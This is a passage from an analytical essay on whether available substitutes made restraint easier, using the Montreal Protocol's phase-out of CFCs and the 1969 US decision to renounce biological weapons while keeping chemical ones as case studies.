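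Waiting to find out whether a substitute works before signing a treaty helps only if someone does the research in the meantime. Dugoua points out that firms have little reason to pay for such research without a guaranteed market, or if their competitors don't have to do the same. The research may therefore not start until a rule is coming. A treaty can be worth signing just for the research it prompts, especially if it allows exceptions for uses where the research fails. One such exception is an essential-use exemption, which lets people keep using a banned product where the use is vital and no feasible alternative exists.

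Countries may also value a substitute differently. Suppose it is worth 7 to country A and 3 to country B. Without a payment, A forgoes the technology and B uses it, so A gets 3 and B gets 6. If B also abstained, A would get 7 and B would get 3. A gains 4 from B's restraint and B loses 3, so a payment of 3.5 from A to B leaves both better off. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 was a bargain of this kind. Canada and Japan stopped hunting seals in the open sea, and Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, gave them a share of the pelts (15% of the harvest, in the 1957 version). The Montreal Protocol's 1990 revision set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs.

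Within a country, the people who benefit from a technology are often not the ones it harms. At s = 7 the country as a whole prefers to abstain, but an industry that ignores the shared harm compares 10 with 7 and sees a loss of 3. The public gains 4, but that gain is spread thinly over everyone, so the industry has the stronger reason to lobby. Only a substitute worth 10 would satisfy it. This may be part of why the United States did so little alone before 1987, even though its own agency later estimated enormous benefits. It also suggests that how large the losers are matters as much as the national balance. DuPont made about half of the CFCs in the American market, but they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue in 1986, so it could afford to lose them.

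Firms that expect to sell the substitute, by contrast, push for restrictions, because a ban creates their market and a stricter ban enlarges it. Most of the firms that patented CFC replacements after 1987 had never patented one before. Such firms can become a new lobby for tighter restrictions after the first treaty is signed.

A patent holder's profits can also make restraint harder abroad. Suppose the substitute is again worth 7 to both countries, but a firm in A holds the patent and charges B 2 for it. Joint restraint now gives A 9 and B 5. B would get 6 by going back to the old technology, so it no longer has enough reason to stay in. A could keep B in by returning a little over 1, and would still come out ahead.

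## Did replacements for CFCs exist before the Montreal Protocol?

Replacements for CFCs in spray cans existed before the Montreal Protocol. For refrigerators, insulating foams and the cleaning of electronic parts, chemists had known since the 1970s which compounds might work, but most of those compounds were still in the laboratory when the protocol was signed on 16 September 1987 (UNEP, *Montreal Protocol Final Act*, 1987). People who have studied the treaty largely agree on this. They disagree about whether knowledge of promising compounds made the treaty possible or whether the treaty caused those compounds to be developed into products.

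### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, turning ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

The same chemistry suggested replacements, because a compound whose molecules contain hydrogen mostly breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which has no chlorine. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years for CFC-12 and about 12 for HCFC-22. Kilogram for kilogram, HCFC-22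 does roughly a thirtieth as much damage to ozone as CFC-12. Edward Parson, a scholar at Michigan Law who wrote a history of ozone protection, told the environmental news site Grist that any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen such candidates as soon as suspicion fell on CFCs.

Spray cans did not need CFCs, and the alternatives were cheaper. Cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFC propellants, and how other large consumer brands followed faster than legislators could act. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched by the time the federal ban arrived in 1978, and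 that Mexico's spray-can makers led a switch there.

A DuPont spokesman nevertheless complained that the timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". Presumably he meant a replacement that DuPont could sell, since the companies that filled the cans had a replacement.

Europe had the same cheap, proven alternatives, but that was not enough to make its aerosol industry give up CFCs. The industry denied that alternatives were available while shipping CFC-free sprays to the American market, as Andersen and colleagues point out. European firms kept CFCs in most of their sprays for about a decade after the American ban. Converting a filling plant took some investment, but once the Montreal Protocol was in place, they moved to hydrocarbons such as butane within a couple of years.

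### DuPont stops looking

DuPont spent about $70 million on replacements in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It reported the results in 1979. According to Parson's summary, it said that replacements were possible in principle, but that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would take ten years of research to develop. He adds that DuPont wanted its audience to conclude that developing replacements would be very hard and might fail.

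DuPont and its competitors had ended their research on substitutes by about 1981. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed extending the limits on CFCs in sprays to other uses. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, did not want new rules. National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 then lowered the expected loss of ozone to 2–4%, from 16% in an earlier report.

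The chemistry of the candidate substitutes was the same in 1978 as in 1982. Years before anyone drafted a treaty, research on them went ahead while regulation looked likely and ended when it no longer did, as the theory of induced innovation predicts.

### From the ozone hole to the treaty

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been collapsing every spring. Models had predicted slow thinning over decades, and nobody had predicted a hole. By 1986, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost spray-can market. That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reran the models with current growth rates. They found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario and advised the company to support a cap at existing production levels. Senior management agreed. The Alliance supported international limits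 in August 1986, and DuPont followed in September. DuPont also decided that year to revive its research on substitutes.

While the American delegation pressed to eliminate CFCs rather than just cap them, DuPont and the other US producers objected that the alternatives were unproven. Parson says they kept objecting until early 1988.

The treaty was a compromise that limited each party's yearly consumption of the main CFCs to 50% of its 1986 level from 1 July 1998, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990). (Maxwell and Briscoe give the year 2000, which the treaty text contradicts.) A 20% cut applied earlier, from July 1993 (Lexaris, a legal database). A draft on UNEP's website left open whether the 50% cut would come eight or ten years after the treaty took effect, and would have let a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least half of world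 consumption, cancel it. That provision may have reflected doubts about the science as much as doubts about replacements. Still, it's hard to see why anyone who thought the replacements were ready would have wanted ten years and the option to cancel.

Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, describe the state of CFC substitutes in 1987. HCFC-22 was widely available and suited some uses. HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioning, existed only in laboratory quantities, and long-term toxicity tests had not begun. An international panel that the EPA convened in 1988 concluded that new compounds would take five to ten years to reach the market, and that the most significant barrier was the absence of global controls on CFCs.

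On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont and the British company ICI opened the first commercial HFC-134a plants in 1990, well inside the panel's minimum of five years. At London in June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and, according to the revised schedule in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, moved the 50% cut forward to January 1995. At Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the end date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

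### Four readings of the same events

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known advocate of the view that replacements came first. His *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, and *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* quotes his claim that American manufacturers "had already initiated a transition to safe CFC-alternatives". The *New York Times* made much the same claim in 2002. The claim is true of spray cans, but for refrigerators, American manufacturers had done no more than restart a research programme by September 1987.

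Parson told Grist that the advances showing the alternatives to be viable "all came after, not before" the decision to halve CFCs, and that the threat of the rule motivated the work. He dates the breakthroughs from early 1988 and says there were many, each for a particular chemical in a particular use. He traces the story that DuPont had a secret breakthrough to a 1993 article in the journal *International Environmental Affairs*, which drew on interviews with ICI executives and, he says, uncritically repeated their belief. The description fits a paper that James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner published there. By 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe described the breakthrough only as something European producers had feared.

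Pielke, who holds that causation ran both ways, replied to Parson. Besides the 1980 patent on HFC-134a, he points to more than 20 applications for patents on alternatives that the company filed immediately before and after the signing. He quotes Karen Litfin, who studied the politics of ozone in her book *Ozone Discourses*: "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation". (She also holds the converse, that without regulation there could be no substitutes.)

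Parson and Pielke disagree less than they first appear to, since Parson grants that DuPont and others had found possible ways to make the compounds in the 1970s. They still dispute how much the promise of a replacement mattered to the negotiators in 1986 and 1987. In mid-1986 the EPA asked DuPont to present what it knew about alternatives, and DuPont, having done no research since 1979, repeated what it had said that year. Audiences in 1979 had taken the message to mean that replacement was next to impossible, but in 1986, with some help from environmental advocates and EPA officials, they took it to mean that a few more years and a higher price would probably make replacement possible. Parson thinks this helped the negotiations a little.

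The technology was the same on both occasions, so it can't explain why governments acted only on the second. The ozone hole and the politics around it had changed. That doesn't refute Litfin, because a condition can be present all along and still be necessary. But it does mean that what she calls a promise was only a list of compounds, a discouraging price and a guess about timing. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also recalled that the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. It depended partly on President Reagan overruling his own officials, and partly on Britain, the main opponent of controls in Europe, leaving the presidency of the European Community.

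The promise of substitutes mattered more once a complete phase-out was under discussion. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would end CFC use by 2000, "provided that safe substitutes are available". Falkner concludes that corporate decisions about technology did more than science or diplomacy to make the full ban achievable. By the 1990 London meeting, the electronics industry had found other ways to clean circuit boards, and the first HFC-134a plants had just opened or were about to. It seems reasonable to say that governments relied on candidates known on paper when they agreed to the 1987 cut, and that companies had proven several substitutes by the time of the 1990 ban.

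### What DuPont wanted

Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise financial motives. The loss of the American spray-can market had left US producers with too many plants, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. The replacements promised better returns because they were hard to make, so only a few large firms could compete, and each planned to specialise in particular compounds. But the replacements had no market, and only governments could create one. The head of DuPont's Freon division said in 1988 that there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there".

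The profit motive explains why a producer might welcome a rule, but it fits DuPont's actual conduct less well. A company that expected to profit from a ban had no obvious reason to fight a 50% cut, and Parson says the industry felt that governments were punishing it for accepting a cap. Maxwell and Briscoe reply, in effect, that DuPont wanted the same transition but over 20 to 30 years rather than the EPA's ten, and that it saw the treaty as protection against a stricter American law. By 1991, when its own plants were making replacements, DuPont was urging the EPA to speed up. The profit motive seems to explain DuPont's conduct better after the replacements existed than before.

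Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials with winning over the US government and DuPont. DuPont's March 1988 decision partly supports this. Its managers accepted their scientists' recommendation in less than a week, and one executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Falkner objects that the panel's report was not conclusive and did not recommend a particular policy, so DuPont could have defended the treaty as it stood, as most CFC users did. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had made the real choice in 1986. All of these motives probably played a part.

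### Twice the price or ten times?

The sources give very different figures for what replacements would cost.

| Estimate | What it covers | Multiple of the CFC price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DuPont in 1979, reported by Parson | Alternatives in general | 2 or more |
| Producers around 1981, reported by Dugoua | Alternatives in general | 2 to 5 |
| EPA's expert team in 1987, reported by Andersen and colleagues | Cost of production | 3 to 5 |
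| ICI in the 1980s, reported by Seidel and colleagues | Selling price of HFC-134a | 6 to 8 |
| Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) | Expected selling price against CFC-11 and CFC-12 | 5 to 10 |
| Actual price in 2015, from Seidel and colleagues | HFC-134a, after inflation | About 2 |

Much of the spread in the forecasts arises because they measure different things. Some give the cost of making a chemical, and others give the price at which a few producers expected to sell it. The difference between the two is the profit that interested DuPont. Some cover the cheapest candidates, and others cover only HFC-134a, which needs a more complicated process. All the forecasts are for the first plants, before competition. In the 1980s CFCs sold for about $1.50 a kilogram, or $3.30 in 2015 money. HFC-134a sold for $7 in 2015, which is 2.1 times as much. Without the inflation adjustment the ratio is 4.7, which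 would wrongly suggest that the EPA's experts were right. DuPont's pessimistic 1979 report therefore came closest on price, if its forecast of "twice or more" is read as twice.

For most users, the price difference mattered less than the multiple suggests. If a refrigerator held 200 grams of refrigerant, the refrigerant would cost 30 cents at $1.50 a kilogram and $3 at ten times that price, in an appliance that cost hundreds of dollars. The larger expenses were redesigning compressors and dealing with equipment that people already owned, so users cared more about the timetable than about the chemical. Still, a manufacturer had no reason to spend the extra $2.70, let alone redesign a compressor, while its competitors did neither. Even the lowest estimate in the table implies that the refrigeration industry would have kept using CFCs unless it was forced to stop.

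The price also depended on the buyer. When several Indian producers asked about a licence to make HFCs, a foreign patent holder offered them a licence at an extremely high fee, a licence with limits on exports, or a minority stake in a joint venture. They declined all three. China used $17 million of its payment from the treaty's fund to help build an HFC-134a plant with its own patented process.

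### Counting patents

Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, tested the rival accounts using American patents and scientific articles. She listed 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs, twelve of them from a December 1988 industry report, and searched for every name each molecule goes by. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Few of either date from before 1987, and their numbers were flat up to that year.

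She drew her comparison group, chemicals with no connection to ozone, from 171 molecules that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. She chose the 28 whose patent counts had moved most like those of the CFC substitutes before 1987, then compared the changes in the two groups. She estimates that the treaty led to 21 extra patents a year for each substitute from 1988 to 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4, and that it increased articles by more than 500%.

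She points out that these figures count some inventions several times, because about 40% of the patents name more than one of the molecules. Her second method treats all 14 molecules as a single substance and compares it with a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of the pollutants that tracks the substitutes' record up to 1985. This method reduces the estimated increases to about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These estimates are safer to quote, and they are still large.

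She also tested the claim that DuPont had secretly finished developing substitutes before the treaty. A firm in that position would have rushed to patent its work once the treaty made it valuable, before a competitor could. Her monthly counts instead show applications climbing gradually, with the increase becoming statistically significant in 1989. HFC-134a patents rose from about one a year to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. DuPont and Allied, the two most active firms, did file some patents in the weeks after the signing that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start but not a finished product.

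Consumer pressure is another possible cause of the rise in patents, since the ozone hole was famous by then. But patents also rose sharply on nearly all of the six molecules, out of 14, that were used only where shoppers never see them, such as in industrial chillers and precision cleaning.

The control group accounts for anything that affected the whole chemical industry, but not for events that affected only CFCs. Several of those came close together: the ratifications and DuPont's withdrawal in 1988, the amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the American law of 1990. Dugoua acknowledges that her estimate covers the treaty together with its ratification, its amendments and the national laws that carried it out, so it is better read as the effect of the whole effort to eliminate CFCs than of the signing alone. The method also misses replacements outside the 14 molecules, which turned out to be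 most of the replacements.

### Replacements nobody had listed

Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15% of the uses that once depended on ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs and similar compounds. They attribute the other 85% to different technologies, better containment and doing without, which included ending production of what they call frivolous products. So even in the standard example of restraint through substitutes, some of the restraint happened without a substitute in the sense used here.

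The electronics industry shows how poor the forecasts were. It cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical firms thought would be harder to replace than the refrigerants, and the US military required CFC solvents for the equipment it bought. In January 1988, AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, announced a cleaning solution based on terpenes, which are plant compounds. Other firms redesigned their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business because customers switched without waiting for it to supply a replacement.

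In refrigeration, by contrast, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. The technical problem was harder, but Falkner thinks the industry's close ties to its chemical suppliers also discouraged a more radical redesign. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. Safety rules kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers had settled on HFC-134a.

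This speed has led some scientists to ask how much the world could have done earlier. Willi and colleagues, who include DuPont's McFarland, calculated the effect of acting in 1975 with technology that, they say, was already available. In their scenario, 97% of CFC use in sprays ends at once, better servicing cuts the remaining production by a quarter, and all use of CFC-113 stops. The assumption about sprays is sound, since North America did almost exactly that by 1978. The rest is less well supported. The replacements they cite for CFC-113 and for CFC-12 in foam date from 1988 to 1990, and AT&T found its solution after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty. These cases are good evidence that chemists *could have* found replacements in the 1970s if someone had made them look, which is closer to Parson's argument than to Sunstein's.

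### Asthma inhalers and the essential-use exemption

In 1987 the common view in industry was that CFCs' essential uses ruled out a complete ban. The essential-use exemption removed that objection, because the uses that were hardest to replace no longer delayed the phase-out of the rest.

Asthma inhalers benefited most from exemptions to the CFC phase-out. The propellants that replaced CFCs in deodorant, such as butane, were unsuitable because patients breathe the gas straight into damaged lungs, several times a day and perhaps for decades, and it has to deliver the same tiny dose of medicine with every press. A new propellant also required new valves, a new formula for each drug and new clinical trials. The American ban of 1978 had already exempted medical sprays for these reasons.

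The parties to the Montreal Protocol set the test for exemptions in 1992. A use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Countries apply for a specific quantity for specific years, and each exemption runs out unless the parties renew it, which keeps up the pressure to find a replacement. Drug companies kept looking for one, and the most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection covers an aerosol that combines HFC-134a with salbutamol, the standard asthma medicine. The United States ended sales of CFC salbutamol inhalers at the end of 2008, three decades after it banned CFCs in hairspray.

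Exemptions for essential uses work only if someone judges correctly which uses are essential, and users are unreliable judges. Electronics firms had insisted that they could not manage without CFC-113, yet most of the large ones later committed to giving it up by 1995. If the treaty had granted exemptions in 1987 based on the industry's claims, firms would have had much less reason to find out that they were wrong.

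### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs trap heat, which was foreseeable because the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had warned in 1975 that their close relatives, the CFCs, were powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a causes about an eighth as much warming per kilogram as the CFC-12 it replaced, so the switch helped the climate too. But HFC-134a still causes more than a thousand times as much warming as carbon dioxide, and its use grew quickly, from no commercial trade in 1989 to 50,000 tonnes a year by the mid-1990s and twice that three years later.

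Whether this was a regrettable substitution depends on the comparison. It was an improvement over CFCs on both counts but, at least in household appliances, a worse choice than the hydrocarbons in the refrigerators that Germans were buying by 1996. Chemical firms and governments wanted "drop-in" replacements that would need little change to existing equipment, and such replacements are bound to be chemically similar to CFCs.

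HCFCs, the intermediate step, ran into problems sooner. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon be unacceptable because it still contains chlorine, and Falkner says that industry and officials largely ignored them in the hurry to get replacements on sale. When environmental groups called for limits on HCFCs, DuPont told Congress in 1990 that no other technology could meet every need in the near term, and argued that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. DuPont had an interest in saying so, since it planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, but the difficulty was real. Firms invest in a replacement because they expect to sell it for years, and a warning that it will be phased out next makes them less confident of that. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and the Copenhagen Amendment brought them under the treaty in 1992.

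The parties took longer to act on HFCs, because the treaty existed to protect ozone and HFCs do almost no harm to it. In 2009 a group under the Dutch scientist Guus Velders published projections of HFCs' effect on the climate, and in 2016 the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase HFCs down but not eliminate them. Andersen and colleagues write that the case for the amendment rested solely on climate, so the parties were using an ozone treaty to address a climate problem that its phase-out of CFCs had helped create. Some replacements for HFCs were already on the market before the amendment was signed, and factories in both rich and developing countries were making them. They included hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which trap very little heat over their short lives.

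## Did nuclear weapons make biological and chemical arsenals dispensable?

Nuclear weapons made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969, but it kept its chemical weapons for another two decades. Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease, such as bacteria and viruses, while chemical weapons, such as nerve agents, poison people directly.

A CFC replacement only had to do the user's job, such as cooling a refrigerator. Governments want weapons both to attack and to deter rivals who have them. A state that keeps germ weapons to answer a germ attack has an in-kind deterrent. If a nuclear threat deters that attack just as well, the state can destroy its germ weapons without giving its rivals an advantage.

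### American policy before 1969

Having nuclear weapons did not at first make the United States more restrained about chemical and biological weapons. Its 1950 policy was to use gas only if an enemy had used it first. From 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima, it was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make its armed forces more effective, according to the National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting*. The government repeated this policy in 1959 and withdrew it in January 1963, but did not replace it with anything equally clear. The 1956 change suggests that having nuclear weapons was not enough to produce restraint.

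By 1969 biological and chemical weapons had become a political problem. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The army had been through a series of accidents and scandals over testing, moving and storing chemical and biological agents, and members of Congress were proposing restrictions. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review in April because he expected the criticism to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, ordered the review in May.

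The main report, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), shows how little the United States would lose by giving up its biological arsenal. The armed forces had eight aircraft sprayers for germs, no missiles to deliver them, and no large stock of dried agent. The programme cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million for chemical warfare. Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, call American capabilities at the time advanced. That was true of research and testing, but the United States had not built the arsenal that its research would have allowed.

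Germs also decay in storage. Replacing the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons and $800,000 a year. By August 1969, the army had stopped replacing its biological stocks while it waited for the review.

### Why keep germs as well as nuclear weapons?

Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials on 30 October 1969 to discuss a draft of the report. According to the minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine the United States using germs first as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would then be using nuclear weapons too. Kissinger asked why it would need germs in that case.

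Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), answered that it depended on how much destruction the United States wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Unlike nuclear weapons, germs can kill or disable people and leave buildings standing. Kissinger asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

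Vannoy had found a task for which nuclear weapons were a poor substitute, but it isn't clear that germ weapons could perform it either, because nobody could reliably confine the disease to the target area.

A summary by the National Security Council staff, written for the same meeting, gave three reasons why lethal germs had no clearly defined military use. They were unreliable and hard to control. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange. Retaliating with them would also be slow, because it would take time to notice an attack, deliver a counterattack, and wait for its victims to fall ill.

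Only the redundancy argument depends on nuclear weapons. Biological weapons would be slow and unreliable even if nobody had invented the atomic bomb, so the review might have found them unattractive anyway. But without nuclear weapons, they might still have been the most powerful weapon available for killing the population of a city. The American biological weapons programme began during the Second World War, before the United States had a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons probably left biological weapons with hardly any strategic role.

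Government scientists had reached a similar conclusion. Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, told the meeting that the military would rarely choose germs, because they take time to incubate and people's response to them is uncertain. A week earlier Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, had reminded Kissinger that the President's Science Advisory Committee wanted the United States to renounce all offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks.

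### The military's case for an in-kind deterrent

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a full biological capability. Vannoy's best argument was that the nuclear deterrent might not always be available. If the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, he said, the Americans could face a strong Soviet germ arsenal that they could not match. He said his staff would recommend that General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, make this point to the full council.

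Nuclear weapons are a dangerous substitute for biological weapons. If governments rely on them to deter germ attacks, any agreement to reduce them may also weaken protection against those attacks. A government that wanted to give up both kinds of weapon would need another form of protection, such as vaccines, sensors or an inspected treaty.

But Vannoy's argument supports an in-kind deterrent only if retaliating with germs would work. The staff doubted that it would, because the retaliation would probably take effect too late to achieve any military objective. Limits on nuclear weapons would not shorten that delay. Kissinger said that even if an enemy used germs first, germs would not necessarily be the best response.

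Vannoy also argued that the United States needed offensive weapons to test its defences. This argument had more success, because researchers can't develop a vaccine or a detector without knowing what an attacker might use. The final policy allowed research on offensive uses as far as defence required. That made the restriction harder to define and harder for outsiders to verify.

Neither nuclear nor biological weapons could reliably deter a hidden attack, because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous doesn't fear retaliation. An enemy agent might release an organism in an American city, and doctors might take the outbreak for a natural one. The council's staff thought the government could do little about this beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. Giving up the biological arsenal therefore did not make the United States more vulnerable to this kind of attack.

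Some officials also saw a use for germs that make people ill without usually killing them. Vannoy described a scenario in which an island's defenders would develop a high fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or ten days, so a landing force could take the island with less fighting. Nuclear weapons could not do that, but few people outside the Joint Chiefs thought the capability was worth the political damage. McRae pointed out that the government had little data on how well such germs would work.

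| Function | Weapon proposed for it | Could nuclear weapons do it instead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing an enemy's population | Lethal germs | Yes, in an all-out war |
| Deterring an open germ attack | Lethal germs | Most officials thought that nuclear and other weapons were enough |
| Deterring a hidden germ attack | None that would work | No |
| Disabling defenders without killing most of them | Incapacitating germs or chemicals | No, but few officials valued this |
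| Making an attacker's army fight in masks and protective suits | Nerve agents | No, but a nuclear threat might prevent the attack |

The decision was also partly reversible. Spiers estimated that going from research to production would take two to three years if the country started from scratch. The notes Kissinger took into the meeting, published as the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, were more optimistic and assumed that the United States could produce germ weapons quickly if it kept its existing plant ready. Being able to restart makes restraint easier, much as having a substitute does.

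### Nixon's other reasons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and limited American biological work to defence. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) gave humanitarian reasons, warning that germ warfare could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He did not say that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons redundant. But a president announcing a step towards peace had little reason to mention that the country could rely on nuclear weapons instead, so the omission is weak evidence about what persuaded him.

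Several political motives also favored the decision. DuBridge wanted it widely publicized to overcome public cynicism about the government's past policy. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department collection of official records, includes a warning from Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled. Nixon also wanted credit. Wampler recounts that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this.

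That August, Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological warfare. The council's staff advised that the United States could support the draft only by limiting itself to defensive research. Giving up the weapons therefore gave the United States a position in the disarmament talks that it otherwise lacked.

A nuclear-armed state may have had another reason to want such a treaty. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. A worldwide ban would therefore deny poorer countries a weapon of mass killing while leaving the American nuclear advantage in place. The minutes do not show anyone making this argument, but it follows from what the officials believed.

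Political pressure can explain why the government reviewed its chemical and biological weapons in 1969, but not why Nixon gave up only the biological ones. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn more public criticism than biological weapons had. If Nixon had mainly wanted to quiet the critics, giving up all chemical weapons would have been at least as useful. He gave up biological weapons because his advisers could find little military use for them.

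The British proposal became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans possession as well as use. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had illegally kept a small stock, including 100 grams of anthrax, despite the American renunciation.

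### Why the United States kept chemical weapons

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried out Nixon's decision, treated the biological and chemical programmes differently. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, but exempted tear gas and herbicides. Wampler's introduction to the documents describes the decision as also ending the offensive chemical programme, but the memorandum contradicts this.

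Chemical weapons were useful in battle because they took effect quickly and stayed roughly where an army put them. They were also useful for retaliation. An army that expects gas has to wear masks and heavy protective clothing, which slows it down. A side that cannot reply with gas bears this handicap alone. Replying in kind forces the attacker's troops into protective clothing too, which removes some of the advantage the attacker hoped to gain.

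The staff noted one weakness in this reasoning. The attackers might have to wear protective clothing against their own gas, even if nobody retaliated.

Chemical retaliation also offered what officials called a middle option, between accepting a chemical attack and starting a nuclear war. The staff doubted that a war in Europe would stay non-nuclear once both armies were using gas, and American intelligence gave that doubt some support. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, about a third of the warheads for Soviet ground-launched tactical missiles in a general nuclear war would be chemical. Soviet planners evidently thought chemical weapons were useful even alongside nuclear ones, for example to kill troops in mountains where blast was less effective.

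The same report judged that the Soviet Union would not start using chemical weapons in a conventional war against an opponent who could retaliate in kind. This was the best evidence for keeping the American chemical stockpile, but it was a judgement about Soviet intentions. Because the United States had both chemical and nuclear weapons, nobody could observe how the Soviet Union would treat a nuclear-armed opponent without chemical weapons.

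### Could nuclear weapons have deterred gas?

The staff summary included the opposite argument, that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack. On this view, the nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons, because the enemy would know that the country had fewer alternatives. The argument was reasonable, but the government did not accept it.

The two sides disagreed about whether a nuclear reply was likely enough to deter a chemical attack. Suppose the attacker would gain 5 units from a chemical attack, and would suffer 1,000 units of harm from a nuclear reply or 10 from a chemical one. The attacker is deterred if the harm from the reply, multiplied by its probability, exceeds 5. A nuclear reply therefore has to be only slightly more than 0.5% likely, while a chemical reply has to be more than 50% likely. But an American president who answered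 a Soviet gas attack with nuclear weapons would have risked a nuclear attack on American cities. The Soviet government might therefore have thought a nuclear reply too unlikely to deter it, however destructive the reply would be.

The United States did not have a strong in-kind deterrent either. It held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, but 13,000 tons of that was First World War-type mustard, and it had stopped producing lethal agents. Its stocks in West Germany would have lasted about five days of large-scale use. Vannoy told the October meeting that an adequate capability meant 8 tons per division per day, which, combined with conventional weapons, would be enough to destroy the Warsaw Pact's forces.

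According to Kissinger's notes, preparing for full-scale chemical retaliation would cost $2–3 billion or more. Britain and Italy had refused to accept stocks on their territory. Laird's department concluded that deterrence required much less, because an enemy could not be sure how much the United States had or what it would do. Kissinger found it inconceivable that the country would rely on chemical weapons if an enemy attacked Western Europe.

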